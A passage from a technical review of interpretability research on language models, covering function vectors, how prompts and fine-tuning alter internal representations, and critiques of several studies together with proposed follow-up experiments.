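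Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads found with instructions but outputs recorded from examples, and the reverse. Both kinds did worse than the unmixed vectors, but in most cases the drop in performance was smaller with the instruction heads. This suggests that the instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, while the example heads are less useful for instructions. Their method didn't find a common representation, but they note that this doesn't prove there is none.

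Function vectors look much more abstract when the target language changes. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made vectors from translations from English into a single language, such as French. Adding one to a model moved the correct translation up the ranking of possible next tokens in all ten languages they tested, including Chinese and Hindi. Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every language pair they used to make the vectors. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean the model translates correctly, because a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th counts as a large improvement. Their results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues, since a function vector can be abstract with respect to the target language and still be specific to the question format.

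### Why the rankings might disagree

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the consistent heads differ from the influential ones. The consistent heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which turn it into an answer in the right format. This would explain why concept vectors only work when the relation is already in the prompt. Or the two sets might work independently, with the consistent heads serving as a backup. Both sets occur in similar layers, which counts somewhat against the first explanation, because a head can only pass information to later layers. But the consistent heads need to be only one layer earlier to do this, so similar average depths don't rule it out.

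A third possibility is that much of the gap comes from the methods. A head that encodes the relation consistently but also carries a strong format signal will get a low RSA score, as in the example with the 90% format part. The two rankings could therefore differ even if the influential heads encoded the relation abstractly.

Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination. Suppose three heads each contribute 1 to a total, and a later head responds only when the total reaches 3. Restoring only one of the three in a corrupted prompt doesn't change the answer, but restoring all three recovers the correct one. Removing heads one at a time can also hide a head's importance because, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes, a backup can compensate for the missing head.

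Averaging over tasks also affects which heads rank as important. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) finds that the important heads depend strongly on the task, so a head that is important only for antonyms may drop out of a ranking averaged over seven relations. The average also mixes heads that support the correct answer with heads that suppress it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates these two groups.

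In at least one case, the same heads are both abstract and influential. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied prompts whose examples follow the pattern ABA or ABB, with arbitrary words in place of the letters. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had traced this task to three groups of heads. The first converts words into variables, the second predicts which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the corresponding word. The outputs of the second group behave like function vectors.

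Wessel patched the outputs of this second group from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the ABA pattern from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words, so the signal that drove the answer did not depend on the words. In two smaller models, the effect was only about half to two thirds as large when the words differed. These results support the first view for one simple task, although Wessel changed the words and not the format.

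On this evidence, the heads with the strongest individual effects carry a lot of format information, and the most abstract heads are not the main individual drivers of answers in familiar formats. This counts against the claim that the most abstract features have the most influence on the model's answers. But the abstract heads may still have an effect together, since none of the studies patched or removed them as a group.

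### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Wessel raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on the ABA pattern from 1% to 86% by adding a function vector to prompts with no examples. When Wessel then switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%, which shows that the vector acts largely through them.

The same method could test whether a concept vector acts through the function-vector heads. A researcher would add the vector to one of the prompts with conflicting examples, in a layer before those heads, and hold the heads' outputs at the values they had without it. If "sweet" no longer gained probability, the vector would be acting through those heads. If "sweet" gained as much as it did when the heads were not held fixed, the vector would be acting through other parts of the model. As a control, the researcher would hold the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads in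 the same layers.

This would show what adding a concept vector can do, but not whether the model normally relies on the concept heads. To test that, a researcher could run ordinary prompts and replace the output of every concept head at once with that head's average over the seven relations. If the concept heads feed the function-vector heads, the function-vector heads should become worse at distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, and the model's answers should become less accurate. If nothing changes, the concept heads may be a backup. Removing both sets of heads would test this, because accuracy should then fall further than when only the function-vector heads are removed.

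The researcher should repeat these experiments with question formats that the model handles badly, because concept heads could matter mainly there, as the attention patterns did in Li and colleagues' transformers. If removing the heads worsened the model's answers only in unfamiliar formats, the first view would be right about generalisation, even though other heads produce most of the answers in familiar formats.

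## Does prompting reorganise representations around the task?

Adding a function vector shifts the activations for every input equally, so the inputs stay in the same arrangement relative to one another. A real prompt may change that arrangement. Suppose a model reads several short stories, each preceded by a question about its emotion. The question may make the model reorganise its representations by emotion, placing sad stories near one another and joyful ones elsewhere. Alternatively, the model may encode emotion, topic and many other features regardless of the question, with the prompt only selecting which of them affect the answer.

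If a prompt selects an existing feature, the representation stays stable as long as a reworded prompt selects the same one. But if each prompt builds its own arrangement, two wordings of a question could produce different arrangements.

### From one question to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used three text datasets and three image datasets, each with two attributes to ask about, such as the topic and emotion of a story or the scene and artistic style of a picture.

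Switching from one question to the other changed the last token's activations by 0.01% to 1% of their squared size in early layers, and by 10% to 100% in the top layers. The arrangement of the activations also came to match the task. For photographs of people, for example, the distances between activations matched the differences in the number of people more closely in deeper layers. In the top layers, this match was clearly better under the question about the number of people than under the other question.

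Some of the match in the top layers is unavoidable, because the last token's activations there determine the first word of the answer, so two stories that both lead to "joy" must have something in common. The maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted between the two sets of activations are more informative. Translation explained the most variance. Affine maps added the next most, then rotation with uniform scaling, and axis-wise scaling and nonlinear maps added the least. The order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs that began with an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?"

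A translation can't bring the sad stories closer together, and a rotation with uniform scaling can't change which stories are nearest to which. Much of a prompt's effect therefore doesn't reorganise the representations. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied the maps to new inputs, axis-wise scaling restored part of the arrangement for the second question. Affine maps were the simplest to restore nearly all of it, and nonlinear maps did slightly better.

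The model's answers depended less on the arrangement. Inserting the translated activations at a single layer was often enough to make the model address the second question, and each more flexible map brought its accuracy closer to the ceiling. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B had to say whether a photograph contained people. After the translation it still said there were people, but after the affine map it said there were four.

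An affine map can stretch, shrink and mix features, but it can't add information that the activations lack. The maps worked on stories they were not fitted to, so the activations under the topic question must already have contained emotion in a linearly readable form. This favours selection. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the change as a reorganisation, which is compatible with selection because strengthening emotion and weakening topic rearranges the stories' representations without adding anything new. The maps only describe the difference between prompts, since a model given the emotion question computes its activations directly from the story rather than converting them from those of another prompt.

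A few of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's published examples suggest that such information is present even when the question has nothing to do with the input. They gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B photographs with the question about the capital of France, then mapped its activations towards those for "How many people are in this image?" When the mapping used only translation, the model answered "two" whatever the photograph showed. When it also used rotation and uniform scaling, the model answered "zero", "five" and "four" for three photographs, matching the answers produced by the real activations from the counting question. These examples don't establish a success rate, and the later layers could still draw on the image.

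### Instructions, worked examples and soft prompts

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured representations in two places, the last token and the average over the tokens of the sentence to be classified, because a change at the last token alone doesn't show whether the model processed the sentence differently. The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B without instruction tuning. The main dataset had 1,000 sentences written by another language model. Each sentence had a sentiment, a topic and an intent (such as literal or sarcastic), with five categories for each attribute. The paper repeated the single-task experiments on two public datasets.

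They compared an instruction prompt that listed the categories, a few-shot prompt with 1 to 40 labelled sentences, and a soft prompt of up to 20 vectors placed before the input. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The table gives the results for Llama, where capacity is the manifold capacity described earlier, a measure of how easily flat boundaries separate the categories.

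| Prompt | Accuracy | Capacity at the sentence's tokens | Capacity at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Better than with up to five examples | Little change | Rises from about layer 8 |
| Worked examples | Better than the instruction with more than five, then levels off | Rises in early and middle layers | Rises most |
| Soft prompt | Better than worked examples | Changes only in late layers | Rises in late layers, to a level between the other two |

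Accuracy was again a poor indicator of how well the model's internal representations separated the categories. The soft prompts gave the most accurate answers but not the most separable categories, and the instruction led to more accurate answers than a few examples did, even though the examples separated the categories better.

The instruction came before the sentence, so it could have changed how the model represented the sentence's tokens, but it barely did. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) reports a similar result for the older models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers put 25 different instructions and random word lists in front of texts and trained probes on the resulting representations. Relevant instructions did not consistently give better probes than irrelevant ones or random words. For film reviews, they also scored how well clusters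 in one version of BERT's representations matched the sentiment labels. The score was 88.42 with no prompt, 88.48 with random words and 88.56 with a sentiment instruction. These models are small and were never good at following instructions, so the result would be weak evidence without the evidence from Llama.

Worked examples did change how the models represented the sentence. The change was almost the same whether the examples had correct labels, swapped labels (such as "Anger" in place of "Joy") or arbitrary letters as labels. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model benefits mainly from seeing similar sentences, and much less from learning which label goes with which sentence. But the swapped labels and letters were applied consistently, so all the joyful sentences still shared a label. A stricter control would give each example a random label.

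Kirsanov and colleagues' multitask experiment suggests that the grouping matters somewhat. Examples labelled by topic or intent made sentiment easier to separate at the sentence's tokens, but examples labelled by sentiment helped more. They did not control for prompt length, which could account for some of the general improvement but is less likely to explain the difference between the labelled tasks.

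At the last token in the final layers, adding more examples of one task made the categories of the other attributes harder to separate, and soft prompts had an even stronger effect. Worked examples therefore seem to clarify many features of the text at first, before the model emphasises those needed for its answer.

This selection can go wrong even when the categories are well separated. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, yet capacity in the final layer hardly changed. Even the worst prompts gave a higher capacity than the instruction did. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the errors to the readout, because the matrix that scores the next token is not aligned with the directions separating the categories. This is plausible, but they infer it from the capacity scores. Training a new classifier on the activations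 from the worst runs would test it directly.

The low scores may also reflect the marking method. The worst runs scored below the 0.2 expected from guessing among five categories. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right label scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so a model that began its answer with another word would fail even if it had recognised the sentiment.

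### When the arrangement exists only in the prompt

Sentiment and topic are familiar from pretraining, so these experiments are more likely to find selection than reorganisation. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a task for which pretraining supplies no suitable arrangement. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid or ring, and gave the model the sequence of words visited on a long random walk between neighbours. The model could learn which words were neighbours only from this sequence. With enough context, the arrangement of the words' representations came to resemble the grid.

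Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used this task to study how straight a path the activations follow from token to token. The idea is that a model can predict the next point more easily if the path continues in the same direction. For activations x₁, x₂ and so on at one layer, each step is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps,

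cₖ = arccos(vₖ₊₁ · vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖)).

Three points in a line give an angle of 0°, and a right-angled turn gives 90°. Unrelated random points in many dimensions give about 120°, because each step tends partly to undo the one before. The straightening at a layer is the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in that layer.

Hosseini and colleagues found that the paths of Gemma 2 27B's internal representations for 600 passages of ordinary prose became straighter through the early layers and were straightest around layers 15 to 25 of 46. The effect was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens. They then put 36 words on a six-by-six grid and tested the model on valid five-word walks that did not appear in the context. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model gave neighbouring words higher scores and the paths for the test walks became straighter. Showing the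 test walk once near the start of a long context made almost no difference to the straightening, which is evidence against the model simply copying the walk.

The correlation between straightening and the scores of neighbouring words was 0.99, but it comes from averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate strongly. A better test of the link between straightening and prediction would compare walks at the same context length and check whether the model predicts the straighter ones better.

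A harder version hid the grid by giving each of its 16 positions four words, and the walk showed one of them at random. Hosseini and colleagues left out some transitions between particular words, but the model still predicted them, and the corresponding paths again became straighter. However, the four words at a position were similar in meaning, such as four animals or four foods, so the model could have learned that animals lead to foods, a new relation between categories it already had. Even in this case, the context seems to have built on existing features.

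Few-shot tasks gave a different pattern. Hosseini and colleagues divided each example into the question (such as "Latvia"), the fixed formatting before the answer, and the answer ("Riga"). They analysed only prompts whose final answer was correct. With more examples, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter, while the path through the question became less straight after the first example. The path through the answer did not change significantly in the country-and-capital task and followed no consistent pattern in the other tasks. In a set of multiple-choice riddles, it was less straight after eight examples than with none.

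Straightening therefore accompanies better prediction when a text continues in a regular way, but it is not a general sign that a model has learned a task from its prompt. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different tasks. Models may instead use one strategy that this measure detects only in long sequences, since a one-word answer provides very few angles to average. The experiments cover one family of models and do not test whether altering the geometry worsens prediction.

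Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) provide some causal evidence from a related task in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They mixed walks from two competing graphs and found that a model represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Patching late-layer activations almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. Steering along the difference between the graphs also worked, while control vectors of equal length did not. They think the model infers the graph structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

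*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that representations come to match the graph, but reports that models often can't use them flexibly for a further task. So prompts can create new arrangements of representations when no suitable one exists, but for ordinary classification, selection among existing features explains more of the evidence.

### What happens when the wording changes?

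If prompts mostly select from what the model already represents, paraphrases should have similar effects. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested this by fitting maps to three rewordings of a target question and scoring them against the activations for the original wording. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a question about emotion, the reworded maps did almost as well as the original map in all but the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B and a question about artistic style, they came close mainly in the deeper layers.

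Maps carried over less well to new datasets. Maps fitted on Llama's emotional stories lost much of their translation component in the deeper layers when applied to passages in different writing styles, though they transferred better in the other direction. Maps for images also transferred only in part. A prompt's effect thus seems more stable under rewording than under a change of input, but this rests on two models and six paraphrases. The scores also average over all inputs, so a few stories could end up somewhere quite different without changing the result much. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not check whether the paraphrases changed any answers.

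Liu and Chu's (2026) results in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* are less reassuring. They put the same questions into 12 templates that meant the same thing and measured the distance between the resulting activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They did not divide it by the size of the activations, which usually also grows with depth, so the figure overstates how far the templates diverge. Setting the difference to zero at one layer made the outputs less sensitive to the template, but this would be expected whatever the cause, because the later layers then start from more similar activations.

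Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* They gave 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions in their original form and with changes of phrasing, format, context or language, about 77,000 prompts in all. They measured how far each change moved a question's internal representation, then removed the part of the movement that a single shift, rotation and uniform scaling could explain for all questions together, which was 93% to 96% of the squared movement. They scored each question's stability as 1/(1 + d), where d is its remaining movement divided by the typical distance between the representations of two questions of the same kind.

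Shi and colleagues scored how stable Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's representations of questions were when the questions were changed, then tested the model on a kind of change left out of the score. Among questions it got right in their original form, accuracy was 83.8% for those with more stable representations and 66.3% for those with less stable ones. This supports a link between stable representations and reliable answers, but some of the gap may come from the kind of question. The gap was wider, at 90.1% against 65.8%, when the researchers scored groups of questions by how well the distances between their representations held up. They also trained a classifier to predict changed answers from the model, the kind of question and the kind of change. Adding how far each question's representation moved improved its predictions by only 1.2 points of AUROC.

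They also replaced the last token's activations for an altered prompt with those from the original prompt. In the final quarter of the layers, this recovered the target answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different question of the same kind. In layers 40% to 50% of the way through the model, the rates were 38% and 36%. The large effect in the late layers is weak evidence about stored knowledge, because activations that close to the output may already contain the answer.

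Together, these studies suggest that rewording moves the representations of most inputs in a similar way, and that the movement specific to one input is small but weakly predicts whether its answer will change. Kirsanov and colleagues' runs with five examples are evidence that a stable representation doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

Shi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the prompts of one kind before measuring movement, so their score can't show which paraphrase changed an answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines individual paraphrases in MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. It collects 158 cases in which a close paraphrase reversed a yes-or-no answer, and finds an internal feature that responds to formal clinical language and often changes sharply between the two wordings. Many paraphrases that don't affect the answer must also change how formal a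 question is, so the useful comparison is with those that change the feature just as much.

A test on matched paraphrases would include that comparison. The researcher would keep each text fixed, precede it with each of ten checked rewordings of the instruction, and record the answer and the activations. After subtracting the shift in activations that each rewording causes in all texts, the researcher would compare the remaining shifts for rewordings that changed a text's answer with those for rewordings that didn't. Because both come from the same text, a difference between easy and hard texts could not explain the result. The analysis would also have to account for the model's initial confidence, since a tiny shift can reverse an answer with a probability of 51% against 49%.

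The researcher should measure the text's own tokens in the middle layers as well as the last token. If shifts in the text tokens' representations there predict which rewordings change the answer, the model is probably processing the text differently under those wordings. If only shifts at the last token in the top layers predict this, the measurement may have detected little more than the new answer.

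## Does fine-tuning produce more stable features than prompting?

A prompted model has to work out the task from its input, so rewording that input can change how the model represents the task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model might carry out the task however the user phrases the request. Its task features would then be more stable than a prompted model's.

Fine-tuning could also make features less stable. A model can fit its training examples by relying on anything they have in common, including their format. Training may also damage general features that the model needs for other inputs. Earlier results support both possibilities. Zeng and Wang's training on whole task sessions raised CCGP for the hidden context, even when the evaluation used different made-up words. But the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned mostly learned a word-matching shortcut.

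### GPT-2 and three prompt formats

Raja and Vats argue for fine-tuning. They used three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 82 million to 355 million weights. They took 1,000 film reviews from IMDb and kept 200 for testing. According to the paper, they used the same five labelled reviews as examples in the prompt and as training data for fine-tuning. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which a probe had to identify the type of task in a prompt.

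| Model | Accuracy when prompted | Accuracy when fine-tuned | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 (smallest) | 48.5% | 82.0% | 67% |
| gpt2 | 49.5% | 85.5% | 60% |
| gpt2-medium (largest) | 53.5% | 87.0% | 73% |

Raja and Vats then changed the prompt format. The prompted models were about as accurate with the question-and-answer format as with the standard one, but much less accurate when the labels were "good" and "bad". Models fine-tuned on the standard format stayed accurate with all three formats. Raja and Vats conclude that fine-tuning lets a model learn the meaning of a task beyond its surface form.

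The prompted scores are too low to support that comparison. About half of the reviews are favourable, so a model that guesses will score about 50% on average. On 200 reviews, its score will be between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, and all three prompted models scored in that range. If a model can't do the task in the first format, its score in a second format can't show whether its task features are stable. For example, a model that answered "positive" to every review would look perfectly stable across the first two formats.

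The fall with "good" and "bad" may have little to do with sentiment either. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so accuracy can fall well below 50% only if the model systematically swaps the two labels or gives answers that don't count. Answers that don't count seem the more likely cause. Raja and Vats searched the model's output for the last keyword, such as "sentiment" or "label", that was followed by a valid label word. Small models like these often keep writing after they answer, and may add more reviews and labels. Unless the output stopped before that, the search could have picked up the label of an invented review.

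The prompts may also have been too long for GPT-2, which can process only 1,024 tokens at once. IMDb reviews average well over 200 words, so five full examples and a test review would often not fit. Raja and Vats do not explain how they shortened the prompts. If shortening removed some of the examples or part of the test review, that alone could explain the near-chance scores.

### Why the fine-tuned models had an easier test

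Raja and Vats describe the fine-tuned models as classifiers, which choose between two outputs and don't have to write a label word. Replacing "positive" with "good" therefore can't disrupt them in the way it can disrupt a prompted model. The fine-tuned models also received each review without worked examples, so the good/bad format changed their input only by ending it with "Label:" instead of "Sentiment:". The prompted models were given new label words in every example and had to produce one of them.

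Changing a word at the end of a long review is a very mild shift. Robustness to it is useful, but a classifier that had learned to count words like "wonderful" and "boring" would be just as robust.

The amount of training data is also unclear. The main comparison specifies five labelled examples, while the appendix on prompt formats specifies four. More importantly, scores of 82% to 87% would be remarkable for such small models trained on five reviews, and are closer to what one would expect from training on all 800 reviews outside the test set. The paper defines the training loss as an average over the five examples, which implies the smaller budget, and the released code should show which number is right. If the models trained on 800 reviews, the experiment compares fine-tuning on 800 examples with prompting on five.

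### What the probes measured

The probes don't provide the missing evidence. They classified prompts as sentiment, addition or factual questions, using final-layer activations averaged over all tokens. An addition prompt contains digits and a film review usually doesn't, so a probe can tell them apart even if the activations contain no feature for sentiment.

In Raja and Vats's results, the middle-sized model scored lowest, although they describe a consistent improvement with model size. The results for gpt2-medium are also hard to reconcile, since the final-layer probe scored 73% but accuracy in the final layers was close to 90% in the layer-by-layer analysis. Raja and Vats interpret their t-SNE plots as further evidence of abstraction, which such plots cannot measure.

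More importantly, the paper reports no probe of the fine-tuned weights and doesn't compare a fine-tuned model's activations across formats. The claim that fine-tuning produces more stable internal features therefore rests entirely on accuracy.

To test the claim, a researcher would need a model that classifies reviews well above chance when prompted. Prompting and fine-tuning would use the same labelled examples, in sets of several sizes such as 8, 64 and 512. In both cases, the model would answer with a label word from a list in the prompt. The researcher would fine-tune one copy of the model on a single format and another on a mixture of formats, using the same number of examples for each, and then test every version on formats not used to fine-tune either copy.

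The main measure would be CCGP for sentiment across formats, computed on middle-layer activations. The prompted and fine-tuned models should be equally accurate in the original format, since a more accurate model will often encode sentiment more clearly, however it learned the task. If the copy trained on one format transferred better than the prompted model, this would support Raja and Vats. If only the copy trained on several formats did so, the benefit would come from varied training data, not from fine-tuning itself. The experiment would need several random seeds because the BERT runs differed so much.

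### Equal accuracy, different clusters

An earlier study, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), matched accuracy in this way but did not vary the format. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with answers labelled A to D. The study fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families with LoRA, aiming for about the accuracy each model reached with five examples in its prompt. It then gave the fine-tuned models the questions without examples.

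They collected the last token's activations at each layer for 9,181 questions and looked for clusters. Their method estimates the density around each point and treats each peak in density as a cluster. If a peak doesn't stand out clearly from the valley between it and a neighbouring peak, the method merges the two, repeating until every remaining peak stands out. It doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, and it works on the activations themselves rather than a two-dimensional projection of them.

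To compare the clusters with the subjects, they used the adjusted Rand index. Take every pair of questions, about 42 million here, and count the pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both questions in the same group or by separating them. If m is that count, n the number of pairs and m₀ the agreement expected by chance, then

index = (m − m₀) / (n − m₀).

A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The first index in the table is the highest value in the early layers. The other two are for the later layers.

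| Model | Accuracy: five examples / fine-tuned | Match with subjects, five examples | Match with answers, five examples | Match with answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% / 64.8% | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5% / 79.0% | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | About 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.1% / 59.9% | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the match between clusters and subjects was below 0.27 in all three models. With five examples, Llama 3 8B had 77 clusters in its fourth layer, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Clusters for related subjects, such as medicine and biology, were close together. The fine-tuned model had fewer clusters in its early layers, and some of them mixed many subjects.

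The examples in the prompts may explain the clusters, so the clusters don't establish that prompting produces more abstract early representations than fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues took their examples from a part of MMLU that contains five questions for each subject. In the usual setup, a history question follows the five history examples and a physics question follows the five physics ones. The only change from standard practice that they report is the order of the examples. If the rest of the setup was standard, two prompts about the same subject shared roughly five sixths of their text. The early layers could then group prompts by that shared text, whatever the final question was about. Related subjects would also be close together, because their examples use similar vocabulary.

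The result suggests that the examples came from the question's own subject, since examples from random subjects would not help a model identify it. A simple control would put physics examples before history questions. If the prompts then clustered with physics, the clusters would reflect the examples, whereas if they still clustered with history, the examples would have helped the model recognise the question's subject.

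The comparison also confounds the effect of fine-tuning with that of the prompt, because only the prompted models received examples. Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early layers much less than the late ones. In Llama 3 8B, questions kept about 50% of their nearest neighbours after fine-tuning at layer 13, but only about 30% at layer 17. The fine-tuned model's mixed early clusters are therefore probably the ones the original model forms when its prompt contains no examples. Giving the fine-tuned model the same five examples would show whether fine-tuning had removed any information about the subject.

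Llama 3 8B was equally accurate with prompting and fine-tuning, but its late-layer activations formed clear clusters by answer only after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues point out that a model can answer correctly without such clusters, as long as each activation is on the right side of a boundary. As the model becomes more confident, the activations move away from the boundaries and separate clusters appear. The clusters therefore suggest that fine-tuning made the model more confident but not more accurate.

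Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from four other sources. With five examples, the early layers of Llama 3 8B again matched subjects at above 0.8, and after fine-tuning, its late layers matched answers most closely, at about 0.15. This is a useful check, though it used the same method and has the same uncertainty about the examples. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the late layers looked similar under prompting and fine-tuning. They think the two methods converge as models become more accurate, but few of their models were large enough to test this.

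### The same examples, in the prompt or in the weights

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used an artificial task to avoid the problem of shared text. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the 100-by-100 grid of pairs into two classes, labelled with the meaningless words "Baz" and "Rud". Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Both methods used the same examples in the same order. Confavreux and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the pretrained weights for each number of examples, and they tested every model on all 10,000 pairs.

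The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but they made different mistakes. The prompted model tended to extend a label along a row or column that contained a number from one of its examples. It also favoured boundaries near the diagonal, as if the question were which of the two numbers was larger. To check this, Confavreux and colleagues varied the angle of the line. The prompted model was most accurate when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. When the true angle was 30° or 60°, its answers implied an angle closer to 45°. The fine-tuned model also did better at the three easy angles, but its answers were less biased towards the diagonal.

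The prompted model was also sensitive to the order of its examples. When the labels strictly alternated, it ignored the numbers in all ten runs and gave every new pair the next label in the pattern. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Fine-tuning mostly avoids this kind of instability because a fine-tuned model sees only one pair at test time and has no sequence of labels to continue.

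Confavreux and colleagues compared representations by computing the cosine similarity between the last token's activations for every pair of inputs, at every layer. The early layers looked similar under both methods. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations pointed in two opposite directions, one for each label, while the prompted model's activations still varied from input to input. The researchers call the fine-tuned pattern a collapse and also found it in Qwen3-8B. LoRA weakened the collapse but did not remove it. The collapse developed as accuracy improved and continued to grow after accuracy stopped rising.

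If this collapse gives all the "Baz" inputs nearly the same representation, the label is encoded very stably, and a classifier trained on one part of the grid should work on another. By that standard, fine-tuning produces the more stable feature. But the collapse also weakens the encoding of everything that distinguishes one "Baz" input from another, such as the size of the numbers.

Prompting had its own instability. The activations for pairs that had appeared as examples in the prompt were more similar to one another than to those for other pairs of the same class. The prompted model therefore strongly represented whether a pair had already appeared in the prompt, which is irrelevant to the correct label.

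Cosine similarity can't show how much information the collapse destroyed. The label may account for so much of the activations that differences between the numbers no longer show up in the score, as with the easy and hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Training a probe to recover the two numbers from the fine-tuned activations would settle this. If the probe succeeded, the model would have kept the information in a less prominent form, still available for a later task.

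Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse might explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse than prompting from few examples. Their task does not show that deficit, since the two methods were about equally accurate on new pairs. All the pairs came from the same grid, so the experiment did not test out-of-distribution generalisation. They acknowledge that the link between the representations and the mistakes is only a correlation. A follow-up experiment could train models on numbers below 50, test them on numbers above 50, and check whether those with a stronger collapse do worse.

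### How fine-tuning can distort good features

A collapse removes differences between inputs. Fine-tuning can also cause trouble by changing the features of familiar inputs while leaving those of unfamiliar inputs as they were. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses this in a network with two linear layers,

f(x) = v · (Bx),

where the matrix B turns an input x into features and the vector v turns the features into an output. Pretraining supplies B. Linear probing freezes B and trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both.

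With a squared error, a training example with input x and correct answer y changes B in proportion to

−(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ.

If an unfamiliar input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and none of these changes affects Bu. The features of u stay as pretraining left them, but the final layer v has changed to suit the new features of the training inputs. The network then applies this changed v to the old features of u.

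A minimal example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. The network has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which it multiplies by v. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs v = 1. The training data contain a single input, (1, 0), and the unfamiliar input is (0, 1). The correct answer to both is 1.

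Every choice of v and b₁ whose product is 1 fits the training data perfectly. The starting point determines which one the network reaches, because small gradient steps keep b₁² − v² constant. If v starts at 0, that difference is 1, and training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. b₂ never changes, so the prediction for (0, 1) is v.

| Training method | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
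|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, v starts at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, v starts at 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| v frozen at 3, only features trained | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five networks make no errors on the familiar input, so neither training loss nor accuracy on similar data would distinguish them. The 2022 paper therefore has to follow the whole path of training from the pretrained weights, which is harder than describing its end point. Its main theorem covers the general version of this linear network. When the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning distorts the features, and its error out of distribution is higher than necessary. Linear probing then does better out of distribution. It does worse in distribution because it can't correct flaws in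 the frozen features.

The proposed remedy, shown in the last row of the table, combines the two methods by training the final layer alone and then fine-tuning the whole network. By the second stage the errors are small, so the gradients are small and the features need to change much less.

The argument depends on the pretrained features being good. If pretraining had left b₂ at 0, the second number would not have affected the network's output, and all five methods would have predicted 0 for (0, 1). Linear probing has no advantage when the frozen features lack information needed for the new inputs. The perpendicular input is also an extreme case. Two film reviews share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on one will also move the features of the other somewhat.

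### Does the argument apply to language models?

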